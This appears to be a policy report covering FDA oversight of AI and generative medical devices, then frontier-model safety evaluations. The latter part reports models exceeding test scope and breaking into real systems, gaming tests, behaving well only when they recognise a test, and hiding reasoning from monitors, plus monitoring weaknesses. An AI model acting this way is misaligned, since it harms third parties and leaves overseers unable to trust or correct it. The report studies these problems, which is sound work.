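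In *How AI is used in FDA-authorized medical devices*, Singh, Bapna and colleagues (2025) reviewed 1,016 authorisations and found that the most common use was measuring or analysing images. Reviewers can test such a device in much the same way as the lender's credit scorer. If software measures a tumour at 14 millimetres, radiologists can measure the tumour on the same scan and compare the results.

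However, the tests measured performance on past scans. In 2025 the FDA asked for advice on monitoring AI devices in use. Medical Device Network reported the agency's view that retrospective tests and static benchmarks, the main evidence for many of these devices, aren't designed to predict behaviour in changing real-world conditions. For example, a hospital that buys a new scanner can't tell from the original test whether the software still works.

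### The attempt to certify companies

In 2017 the FDA launched the Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) pilot with nine companies. The agency had focused on assessing products, but under Pre-Cert it would assess the company first. A company that passed an "excellence appraisal" of its culture and processes could then get a shorter review for its software, or perhaps no review for low-risk products. In return, the company would monitor how its products performed in use.

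Lenz (2022), in *FDA's Pre-Cert Pilot Ends. Will there be a Sequel?*, explains that the agency couldn't test Pre-Cert properly because a pilot with nine companies produced little evidence. The agency also had to limit the formal trial to De Novo requests, and each request would have created controls that would also have bound competitors outside the pilot.

The FDA therefore went back to old applications to see whether an appraisal could have replaced some of the software documents. Reviewers found an appraisal useful either as a short statement that the company had passed, with no further review, or as a full report that they could examine alongside the device. A summary of intermediate length was the least useful. But Lenz points out that a full report may take a company as much work as the documents it replaces.

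The agency never became confident that it could identify devices for which an appraisal of the company would be enough by itself. Its doubt was sensible, because a well-run company can still train a model on unsuitable scans, and a review of the company's culture doesn't measure how many tumours the model misses.

The Pre-Cert pilot ended in September 2022. According to the FDA's *Digital Health Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* page, the agency concluded that fast-changing devices could benefit from a new regulatory approach, but that this would require legislation. The agency didn't specify what the legislation should contain.

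### Approving changes in advance

The second approach keeps the product review but extends it to future versions. In a predetermined change control plan, a company describes the changes it expects to make and how it will test them. If the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make those changes without a new submission.

The agency proposed these plans for AI in a 2019 paper. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that plans appeared as early as 2020, before Congress explicitly authorised them in 2022. The agency issued final guidance on plans for AI devices in August 2025.

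Suppose a company sells software that flags collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. In the original test, it flagged 184 of 200 collapsed lungs (92%) and correctly left 720 of 800 other X-rays unflagged (90%). The company's plan might contain the following:

| Part of the plan | Content |
|---|---|
| Change | Retrain the model with X-rays from two more brands of scanner |
| Test | 1,000 X-rays that the developers haven't used, 200 of which show a collapsed lung |
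| Pass criteria | At least 184 collapsed lungs flagged and at least 720 other X-rays left unflagged |
| Notice to hospitals | A new version number and updated instructions |

The second version flags 188 collapsed lungs and leaves 731 of the other X-rays unflagged, so the company can release it immediately. The third flags 192 but leaves only 704 of the others unflagged, so it fails, even though some hospitals might prefer it. The company needs a new submission if it wants the software to flag tumours as well, because that changes the intended use.

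Repeated testing can undermine such a plan. A version that detects only 90% of collapsed lungs in the long run would still flag at least 184 out of 200 about one time in five. A company that tries many versions on the same X-rays could therefore have a worse one pass by luck. A good plan limits the number of attempts or requires new X-rays for each one.

### Why the plans suit generative models less well

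Now suppose the company sells a tool that drafts the radiologist's whole report, using a language model it rents from a vendor. The plan allows the company to switch to the vendor's next model if the drafts still mention at least 184 of the 200 collapsed lungs. The new model passes, but it also recommends follow-up scans, which the old model never did and the test doesn't check.

The company could add a test for follow-up advice, but it would have to think of that test before seeing the new model. The classifier's plan only has to cover two kinds of error, but a drafted report can go wrong in many more ways, and the next version may make mistakes that the current one doesn't.

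A new kind of output can also change what the device is for. The FDA gives the example of a tool that summarises a patient's appointment. If the tool invents a diagnosis the doctor never raised, it has gone from summarising to diagnosing. The maker's stated purpose hasn't changed, but the agency can no longer be sure of the limits of the device's use.

Finally, the vendor may change the model without involving the device maker. In *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), the consultancy Innolitics proposes rerunning a standard test every night. This could detect an unannounced change within a day, but patients might already have used the new version by then. A contract that fixes the model version would be better if the vendor will agree to one.

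### Whether the FDA has authorised a generative device

The Congressional Research Service reported on 10 June 2026 that the FDA didn't appear to have authorised any device using generative AI. Innolitics disagrees and cites UpDoc, which the FDA cleared in December 2025 (K253281).

UpDoc's patients can report their blood sugar, meals, symptoms and insulin use by voice or chat. A separate part of the software calculates the dose, following a treatment plan that a clinician set up. According to the law firm McGuireWoods, the company announced on 25 June 2026 that this was the first cleared medical software with patient-facing large language models.

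The FDA's public records on UpDoc don't mention a language model. The *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* calls the chat component a "Conversation Service (UpDoc Agent)". The predicate, the earlier device to which UpDoc was compared, was d-Nav, an insulin calculator into which patients type their readings. UpDoc submitted software, cybersecurity and usability tests, but no clinical study.

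The agency also authorised a change control plan for UpDoc. It covers default settings, new insulin products, dosing features, the user interface and methods of entering data. Every change must pass all the automated tests and keep the dosing logic deterministic, so that the same inputs always give the same dose. The plan doesn't list replacing the language model.

The Congressional Research Service's report came out two weeks before UpDoc's announcement, so it can't settle the dispute. But in September a spokesperson for the health department, which includes the FDA, told MedTech Dive that the agency still hadn't authorised a generative device. The FDA's 2024 paper defined such a device as one in which generative AI is "integral to the device's output or functionality". Officials may have decided that UpDoc's chat function doesn't meet this definition, although they haven't explained this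 publicly.

The FDA appears to have authorised no device that it counts as generative, but has probably cleared one that contains a language model. A device's absence from the FDA's list of AI devices would prove little, because the agency compiles the list mainly by looking for AI-related terms in public summaries. The agency plans to explore ways of tagging devices that contain foundation models.

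UpDoc's design is a practical way to fit a language model into the old system, since a reviewer can test the dose calculator with ordinary methods. But if a patient says "118" during the conversation and the app records "180", the calculator will work correctly but use the wrong number. The software reduces this danger by limiting each adjustment to 20% by default. The FDA's decision summary doesn't give an error rate for the conversation.

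Other generative products have reached patients without authorisation. A pilot called TEMPO lets companies collect real-world data while exempt from premarket requirements, and one participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy through phone calls with an AI voice agent. Dexcom added generative wellness advice to its glucose sensors in 2024 and said the feature didn't need a premarket submission. The FDA has given "breakthrough" status to several generative tools, including one that drafts chest X-ray reports, but this status doesn't allow companies to sell them.

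### Two advisory committee meetings

The FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee first met on 20 and 21 November 2024 to discuss medical devices that use generative AI. Aldo Badano, an FDA scientist, compared three ways to evaluate them: benchmarks, expert judgement and evaluation by another model. Benchmarks allow large-scale comparisons, but a developer can tune a model too closely to them. Speakers at the public hearing emphasised monitoring devices after they are sold.

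The second meeting, on 6 November 2025, covered mental health. According to the FDA's *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025), the agency had authorised fewer than twenty digital mental health devices, none of which used AI. Tens of thousands of mental health apps were available to the public, mostly as wellness products that the agency doesn't review. Better tests for devices wouldn't apply to these apps unless the FDA also changed which products it regulates.

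### Risk by activity and consequence

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper with 26 questions about medical devices that use generative AI. The agency stresses on its *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* page that the paper is neither guidance nor draft guidance and doesn't change policy. The FDA also left open whether it has the legal authority to do what the paper discusses.

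The paper would assess the risk of each function on two axes. One is how independently the function acts, and has four levels: giving information that doesn't direct the user, directing the user towards an action, acting under a clinician's supervision, and acting alone. The other is how much harm could result if someone relied on a wrong output. Innolitics gives some of the paper's examples:

| | Less serious consequences | More serious consequences |
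|---|---|---|
| Gives information or advice | Suggests hydrocortisone for poison ivy | Advises whether chest pain needs emergency care |
| Acts alone | Prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat | Starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke |

A maker couldn't lower the risk rating by adding "talk to your doctor" to advice that otherwise tells the patient what to do. The FDA would also consider how a conversation develops, since a chatbot might begin by explaining what causes chest pain and, ten messages later, tell the patient to stay at home. Patients may need more protection than clinicians because they are less able to recognise a bad answer.

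Unnecessary alarms count as failures too. Suppose 10,000 people ask a chatbot about chest pain and 200 of them have an emergency. A chatbot that sends everyone to hospital catches all 200 but causes 9,800 unnecessary visits. Another sends 1,000 people, including 190 of the emergencies, so it misses 10 patients but causes only 810 unnecessary visits. To compare the two chatbots, testers need the rates of both missed emergencies and unnecessary visits. Although the chatbots write free text, testers can calculate these rates by counting which people are told to go to hospital.

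### Testing a device like a clinician

The FDA is considering a "competency-based" approach for generative devices, which accept too many possible inputs for anyone to test them all. The approach is similar to how doctors are assessed. Examiners can't test a doctor on every future patient, so they test a sample of knowledge and skills, and the doctor then works under supervision.

The first stage is benchmarking, which means running many tests without involving patients. Testers would examine the finished device, including its instructions and safeguards, and not just the underlying model. They would choose from ten elements according to the device's use and risk:

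| Group | Element | What testers might check |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Recognising emergencies | Does the device escalate early enough, and only when necessary? |
| Safety | Staying within scope | Can users manipulate it into other tasks? Does it refuse proper requests? |
| Safety | Handling uncertainty | Does it sound confident when the evidence is contested or outdated? |
| Clinical skill | Medical knowledge | Does it follow current guidelines and notice drug interactions? |
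| Clinical skill | Gathering information | Does it ask enough questions before suggesting a diagnosis? |
| Clinical skill | Calculation | Does it adjust doses for weight and kidney function? |
| Clinical skill | Communication | Do patients understand it without trusting it too much? |
| Generalisability | Reliability | Does its advice stay consistent when someone rephrases the question? |
| Generalisability | Performance across groups | Does it work for different accents, dialects and levels of literacy? |
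| Agents | Safe action | Does it notice failed tools and wait for approval before irreversible steps? |

Public benchmarks have known weaknesses. The underlying model may have been trained on the answers, models may already score close to 100%, or the questions may not resemble real patients' problems. The FDA asks whether independent third parties could maintain test data and do some of the assessments. Shared private tests would make devices easier to compare, though someone would have to keep replacing the questions.

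The second stage is clinical confirmation. The paper describes five methods, which expose patients to increasing risk:

1. In a retrospective evaluation, the device processes real patients' past data, with some synthetic cases where data is scarce.
2. In shadow deployment, it processes live cases but nobody uses its output for care.
3. Trained actors play patients and talk to the device.
4. Clinicians judge its output on real cases, sometimes without knowing whether it came from the device.
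5. In a prospective study, researchers follow patients as they or their clinicians use the device. Some of these studies would be randomised trials.

The methods test different things. For example, old transcripts are of limited use for testing a chatbot that asks its own questions. If a nurse never asked whether the pain spread to the patient's arm, the transcript won't contain the answer. An actor can answer the question, but may describe the pain more clearly than a frightened patient would.

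Many of a device's outputs have no single correct answer, so the paper suggests comparing the device with either a panel's consensus or "a median clinician in practice". The choice could decide whether a device passes. If a panel identifies 95% of the follow-up tests that patients need, the median clinician 80% and the device 88%, the device would pass only when compared with the median clinician. The paper also allows a language model to act as the judge, provided it is held to the same standard of independence from the maker and the model developer as a human expert.

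The comparison with doctors is useful but imperfect. Examiners have long experience of how doctors who pass exams go on to perform. They have much less experience of this with language models, which can answer a difficult question correctly and then fail on a simple variation of it. Unlike a doctor, a model can also change overnight when its supplier releases an update. The reliability tests partly address the first problem, and repeated benchmarking partly addresses the second.

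### Less evidence before sale and more monitoring after it

The FDA asks whether it should accept more uncertainty about a generative device before sale if the maker monitors it closely afterwards. The maker could repeat the original benchmarks, have independent clinicians review samples of real conversations, and look for gradual changes in performance. The agency also asks whether AI systems could do some of this monitoring.

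Innolitics strongly supports the idea. It argues that a premarket study covers one version and one group of patients, months before launch, while monitoring can reveal failures that nobody predicted. Its other argument is financial, since companies could pay for more of the evidence after they start earning revenue. (Innolitics helps companies develop devices and get them through FDA review.)

Monitoring after launch is valuable, but it is a weak substitute for premarket testing when failures are rare and serious. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice in one conversation out of 2,000. A premarket test of 1,000 conversations would miss the problem about 61% of the time. If the chatbot then has 50,000 conversations a month after launch, it will give about 25 patients dangerous advice each month. Clinicians who review a random sample of 500 conversations a month will miss all 25 in about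 78% of months.

The maker could improve on this by screening every conversation for warning signs and following up patients who later go to hospital. The random sample alone might be enough for advice about poison ivy, but for chest pain the FDA should want strong evidence before the first patient uses the device.

Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that vendors should make sure their products continue to work well, but that this is "not always happening". Large academic hospitals do a lot of their own monitoring, which smaller clinics may not be able to afford.

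### Information about the underlying model

A device maker that pays to use another company's language model may know little about how that company trained it. The FDA therefore suggests a voluntary "master file", in which the developer would give the agency confidential information about the model's design, training data and known medical failures, and about how the developer plans to announce updates. Device makers could then refer to the file, with the developer's permission, without seeing its contents.

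Brigid Bondoc, a lawyer at Morrison Foerster, compared this to an existing arrangement for drugs. A company that makes gel capsules can tell the FDA what is in them without revealing the recipe to the drug company that buys them. But the FDA can learn more about safety from a capsule's recipe than from a model's training data, because chemists understand the ingredients far better than anyone understands how training data affects a model's medical advice.

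Applied Clinical Trials (2026) notes that a master file would not authorise the model for any medical use, so the device maker would still have to show that its own product is safe and effective. The FDA also acknowledges that model developers have "limited incentive to disclose" and asks what would make the files useful. Device makers could provide an incentive by choosing models that come with a file.

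Federal certification rules for health records software required more public disclosure. A 2024 rule made developers of certified products give users "model card" details about the predictive tools supplied with those products, such as their intended use, training data and validation. In December 2025 the health department proposed removing this requirement, but it is unclear whether the removal is final.

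### Comments and objections

The comment period closed on 19 October 2026. RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the FDA received more than 500 comments offering widely varied advice. Reuter's *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (2026) lists patients, healthcare providers and device companies among the commenters.

In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, supports the two risk axes but wants the FDA to refine them. It warns that a badly calibrated framework could delay patients' access to useful tools or discourage investment. It also wants the framework to exclude software that isn't legally a device. By contrast, Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a nonprofit for young adults with chronic conditions, told MedTech Dive in September that chatbots and AI companions need more oversight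 even if companies don't market them for health.

Lawyers and consultants have raised more technical objections. In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026) argues that benchmarking and clinical confirmation are largely new names for verification and validation, which device makers already do. Verification checks that a product meets its specification, and validation checks that it meets users' needs. Lenz's more serious objection is that the paper being criticized doesn't explain how to write the specification for a device with varied outputs. A company can't set a pass mark for a chatbot's advice until it has decided what good advice must include.

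Lenz also doubts that the FDA will accept less evidence before sale. Existing guidance allows this for some devices, but in Lenz's experience the agency has been reluctant to do it.

Covington points out that the paper doesn't connect the risk grid to Classes I, II and III, or specify how much evidence each part of the grid would require. A company can work out that its chest-pain chatbot is risky, but not whether it needs to run tests with actors, a randomised trial or both. The paper also doesn't settle which generative functions are devices. This omission may matter most in the short term, because many companies are designing products to stay outside the FDA's rules until the agency clarifies what evidence it wants.

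A lack of legal authority could be another obstacle. The FDA ran Pre-Cert for five years before concluding that it needed new legislation, and it might also need legislation to require continuous monitoring. Congress has ordered the agency to report on any legal changes it would need to oversee AI devices after sale. Lenz thinks most of the proposals for testing before sale fit within existing processes.

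Covington expects that formal policy could take months or years. The FDA doesn't have to wait for that policy before authorising a generative device, since it accepted the first change control plans five years before it published final guidance on them for AI.

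## Alignment and dangerous-capability evaluations of frontier models

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at any given time. Their developers test them for severe dangers, such as helping someone build a biological weapon or working against the people who run them. The developers also write most of the rules for these tests. The tests have gone out of date faster than those for banks or medical devices, sometimes within months.

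### Who does the testing

A safety framework is a policy in which a developer sets capability thresholds and describes the safeguards it will need when a model crosses one. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). With each new model, developers usually publish a system card that describes the model and reports test results. Anthropic also publishes a risk report every three to six months, in which it argues for its estimate of the overall level of risk. These reports also cover unreleased models that the company's staff use.

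Some outside organizations also test the models. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), founded in 2023, has studied more than 30 frontier systems, including their abilities in hacking, chemistry and biology. METR, a nonprofit, tests models and reviews companies' risk reports. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it assess the AI agents they use internally. The EU's Code of Practice requires signatories to evaluate their models but lets them choose the tests.

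### Capability tests and alignment tests

A capability test measures whether a model can do something dangerous when testers try hard to make it, while an alignment test measures whether the model would do such a thing without being asked. For example, a tester might measure capability by ordering a model to break into a simulated company network. To test alignment, the tester might leave an administrator's password in one of the network's logs, ask the same model to tidy the logs, and see whether it uses the password.

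A failed capability test is a simple basis for a safety claim:

1. To cause a certain harm, a model would need to be able to do a certain task.
2. Skilled testers tried to get the model to do the task, and it couldn't.
3. The model is no more capable in use than it was in the test.

This argument doesn't depend on what the model is inclined to do, unless the model failed the task on purpose. But if the next model succeeds at the task, the argument's second step is false, and the developer has to show that the model wouldn't cause the harm or that safeguards would stop it. Both are much harder to establish.

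Anthropic's February 2026 risk report put the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research in any field at "very low". Its evidence included a survey of how people used the model. METR (2026) criticised the survey's small sample, coarse answer options and framing, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but accepted it because its own evaluations, and the lack of public reports of Opus 4.6 automating any key field, indicated that the model wasn't capable enough.

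Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* also starts its argument about misalignment with capability. The first of eight claims is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do harmful things without anyone noticing. Later claims are that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone undetected, and that safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if it has.

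The overall risk can depend heavily on the first claim. Suppose, for illustration, that a model has a 5% chance of strong covert capabilities, a 5% chance of severe hidden misalignment and a 40% chance of getting past the safeguards. If the three are independent, the risk is 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.1%. If the next model certainly has the covert capabilities and the other two probabilities stay the same, the risk is twenty times higher, at 0.05 × 0.4 = 2%.

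### Saturated capability tests

Developers often choose capability tests that are easier than the harm they worry about, so that a model's failure is reassuring. A model that can't answer textbook questions about viruses probably can't guide someone through making one, though a model that answers them all might still be useless in a laboratory. Once models score near the maximum on such a test, developers can no longer use it to rule out the danger, but the high scores don't show that the models are dangerous.

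According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic still rated the risk from automated AI research as "low", but with less conviction because its best task-based evaluations had saturated. It had also revised the threshold for this risk, which SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) describes as twice the pace of AI progress before AI began to accelerate it. No test of a single model can measure this, so Anthropic has to estimate how fast its models would have improved without AI's help.

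Anthropic wrote publicly in August that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), this claim was less certain in the private version, and METR calculated a speedup factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. METR then did its own analysis of Anthropic's benchmark scores and estimated that they had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other assumptions about task difficulty gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of them fitted the data about equally well.

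The threshold of two lies well inside these ranges, so the measurements couldn't show whether Anthropic had crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

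METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, is the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, to find each task's length, and runs the model on the same tasks. If a model solves nearly all the ten-minute tasks, half of the two-hour tasks and few of the eight-hour ones, its time horizon is two hours. The measure has no pass mark. In METR (2026), one of the measure's main authors warns that many people overstate its precision and that it doesn't show how long a model can work independently.

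The same author wrote in January 2026 that time horizons had grown about sixfold in nine months, or doubled every three and a half months. At that rate, horizons would grow from two hours to 16 in less than eleven months. If the longest tasks in the set take people 16 hours, the set can't measure horizons much longer than that. Adding 20 tasks of 40 hours each and timing three people on each task would take METR 2,400 hours of skilled work and extend the range by less than five months of progress.

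Leaked answers are another problem. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that 64 tasks in HCAST, a collection METR uses for this measure, have public solutions that models have almost certainly seen in training. These make up about 34% of the collection, but it isn't clear how many are among the 97 tasks that METR selected. Leaked answers make a model look more capable than it is, so they could cause a false alarm but wouldn't hide a dangerous ability.

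### Tests that a model can recognise

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. It is a particular problem for alignment tests, because a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test will still get a good result. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Its main disagreement was that evaluation awareness might have weakened the alignment assessment. Five months later, an Anthropic risk report listed as a limitation the possibility that evaluation awareness was more common than the company believed.

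Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of tempting situations but never when it recognises a test. Testers write 1,000 scenarios, and the model recognises 900 of them as tests. It misbehaves in 5 of the other 100, so the testers report a rate of 0.5%, a tenth of the true figure. Writing 10,000 scenarios of the same quality would reduce the margin of error but leave the estimate at about 0.5%.

Training can also make test scores misleading, even when a model is unaware that it is being tested. Companies train models to behave well in situations that may resemble the tests. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that this makes it hard to tell whether a good score on an alignment benchmark reflects the model's general behaviour or whether the model has only learned to game the benchmark. The International AI Safety Report 2026 also warns that models increasingly distinguish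 tests from real use and exploit loopholes in tests, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release.

Models can also mistake a real situation for a test. This may have happened in four cases described in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during tests. Testers had told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake had left the test environment connected. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. It found the fourth while collecting transcripts to share with METR, then searched a broader set of 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

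These cases are ambiguous evidence about alignment. A model that breaks into a computer it believes to be simulated may just be doing the exercise, or it may be ignoring clear signs that the computer is real. Anthropic told Congress in a letter that the cases were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration, not misaligned goals. It later retreated from that letter, according to a list of criticisms in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

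### From chat to agents

Early safety tests were mostly conversations in which a tester sent a harmful request and checked whether the model refused. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how national institutes from several countries tested two models this way in ten languages. They translated over 6,000 prompts and had both people and a language model judge the replies.

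For their next exercise, the institutes switched to testing agents. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports on about 1,500 tasks involving leaks of sensitive information and fraud, with about 1,200 software tools available to the agents. The highest safety pass rate in any language was about 57% for one model and 35% for the other. In an earlier conversational exercise, the highest rates had reached about 99%. The two exercises used different models and topics, which may explain part of the gap.

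The agents' results were also harder to judge. An agent may plan to leak a customer's file and fail only because a tool breaks, so testers must read all of its steps as well as check the outcome. The two judge models disagreed with human reviewers in about 23% and 28% of cases, and were more lenient than the reviewers in most languages. In a separate set of hacking tests, the agents ran into faults in the test computers on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed. Such faults can make a model look less capable than it is, which is more dangerous in a safety test than making it look more capable.

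Agents may also cheat. UK AISI describes a hacking test that was impossible to solve because of a mistake in its setup. A model taking the test ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's test infrastructure, and set off a security alert. The institute now uses an automated monitor to count cheating attempts, but treats the counts as lower bounds because the monitor misses some.

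A more serious case came from a test in which AISI asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI gave the model internet access because a real attacker would have it. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI designed the test to measure capability, but the results also provided evidence about alignment.

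UK AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests. On 1 October, it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most of its testing, with tighter limits on internet access, real-time monitoring and a review of how it designs tests. The new limits seem necessary, but a model without free use of the internet may fail at an attack that a criminal with the same model could carry out.

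### Groups of agents

Companies increasingly run many agents together, and a test of one agent may not predict how a group will behave. An agent that would rarely cheat alone might copy a teammate that cheats and gets away with it. In a hypothetical network of 256 agents, for example, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour might cheat, compared with 2% of the rest.

At these rates, the same model can look honest or dishonest depending on the network. If a tenth of the agents have a cheating neighbour, about 6% of all agents cheat (0.1 × 44% + 0.9 × 2%). If half of them do, 23% cheat. A system card that gives one cheating rate, measured on single agents, would be accurate but of little use to a company that runs 256 agents. Testers could also run groups, but they would have to choose the group size, the links between agents and the number of agents that cheat at the start.

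### Written reasoning that reveals less

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Evaluators read this text to find out why a model did something, whether it recognized that it was being tested and whether it failed on purpose. Reading the text has partly made up for the weaknesses of other tests, but it helps only if the model does its important thinking in writing.

UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties evaluators rely on are weakening. One experiment measured how hard a maths problem a model could solve without writing down any steps. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study. The best earlier model managed only six-minute problems.

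In one study, researchers told models to leave certain things out of their written reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones but still had difficulty keeping it up over tens of thousands of words. The researchers also found that recent models got past monitoring more often than earlier ones. The study doesn't show how often models leave things out without being told to.

A model that can do 40 minutes of maths without writing out its reasoning can't necessarily plan a 40-minute deception that way. The trend is still worrying, and developers may find it hard to avoid. Wang and co-workers at OpenAI reported in November 2026 that the ability to reason without writing closely tracks improvements in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. If so, a developer could lose useful evidence just by improving its next model.

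AISI had anticipated this in a May report on how oversight might get worse, which drew on 25 expert interviews. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* summarises the report. By December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, found that some of the properties were weakening "faster than we anticipated". Cryptographers also expected SHA-1 to weaken, but they already had SHA-2 to replace it, whereas AISI says that no other method can yet fully replace visible reasoning.

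### How companies changed their rules

Under the original idea of a safety framework, a company would add specified safeguards or stop if tests showed that its model had crossed a threshold. This works only while the tests give clear answers. In October 2025 Anthropic tried out a written argument about the overall risk from its models. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) described this as practice for possible future obligations under the company's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) and concluded that the risk from the models of summer 2025 was "very low, but not fully negligible". METR reviewed the report in *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

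Risk reports are now a regular part of Anthropic's policy. They can combine many kinds of evidence, and they let the company correct itself. In August it raised its rating for misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". It also raised an earlier rating for chemical and biological weapons after finding an eleven-month gap in one of its filters for dangerous requests.

One criticism Mowshowitz lists is that the third version of the RSP also dropped Anthropic's commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it couldn't provide enough assurance about risk. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. A rule that requires a company to stop when a test gives a certain result is of little use once the test has saturated. But a company with no fixed rule can always find a reason to continue, especially if its competitors are continuing.

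After an accident in which a research model gained limited internet access, OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026 and changed its procedures. In November it reported that frontier training now runs without live internet access and that a central system can halt a job's output within 35 seconds. It had also introduced safety cases, and it now requires one review before staff can use a research model and another before release. The review before staff use matters because a model can do harm inside the company long before any customer uses it.

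### METR's October review

METR published its review of Anthropic's August claims about misalignment on 20 October 2026. Anthropic had concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July. METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. It gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or to the training meant to make the models behave well.

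In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Some examples Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

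The doubt about the methods is the most important of these findings. Suppose a reader initially puts the chance of high risk at 20%, and the methods rate the risk "low" in 95% of cases where it is low but also in 70% of cases where it is high. After seeing a "low" rating, the reader should still put the chance of high risk at about 16%. If the methods rated a high risk "low" only 10% of the time, that chance would fall to about 3%.

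METR's reason for agreeing is also temporary. Limited capability was a good argument in July, but Anthropic is trying to make its models more capable, and METR estimates that they are improving about twice as fast as before. If safeguards and alignment tests don't improve quickly, the same review of a later model could reach the opposite conclusion.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report, and Anthropic could have blocked publication or removed any part of the text. It made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions in response to the company's comments. Still, when a company can veto a review, readers have reason to wonder whether others were blocked.

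### Evaluators inside the companies

Amodei promised in September 2026 to give outside evaluators continuing access much like an employee's, and compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Anthropic began with six METR staff on 15 October. According to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, a Japanese news report, they got company computers, office space and nearly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk team. METR's terms have varied a lot from one project to the next:

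| | Review of misalignment claims (October) | Assessment of AI research speed (November) | Team inside Anthropic (from 15 October) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What METR could see | The internal risk report | Scores of unreleased models, training data on their progress, interviews with researchers | Internal tools and systems |
| Anthropic's power over publication | Could veto the review or redact any of it | Could redact non-public information | No veto, but can require narrow redactions |
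| Redactions | None | Most of the evidence that METR found most informative | Not yet known |

METR's November assessment, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), shows the limits of better access. The evaluators saw more than they had expected to, but they didn't test the unreleased models themselves. They could publish their main conclusions, but Anthropic removed much of the supporting evidence because it could help other developers move faster. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement more than METR itself was happy with.

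In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can withdraw any authority it has granted. METR has also acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them. An accountant with ties this close would often have to decline the audit.

The comparison with banks makes the arrangement look better than it is, because a bank can't ask its supervisors to leave. But METR has criticized Anthropic bluntly, and an evaluator that mainly wanted to please the company wouldn't have called the company's report far from adequate. METR's lack of authority seems a bigger problem than the friendships, because it can publish a finding that a model is dangerous but can't stop Anthropic from using the model.

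Cotra, who has worked on METR's investigations, thinks talk of auditing is premature because companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to verify and there are no settled methods for measuring the risk. Cotra argues that outside investigators should instead focus on producing new evidence and publish as much of it as they can, so that other companies can copy what works and independent scientists can judge how good the evaluators are. In one such investigation, a METR staff member spent three weeks trying to defeat part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security. METR reports that the attempt revealed several new weaknesses.

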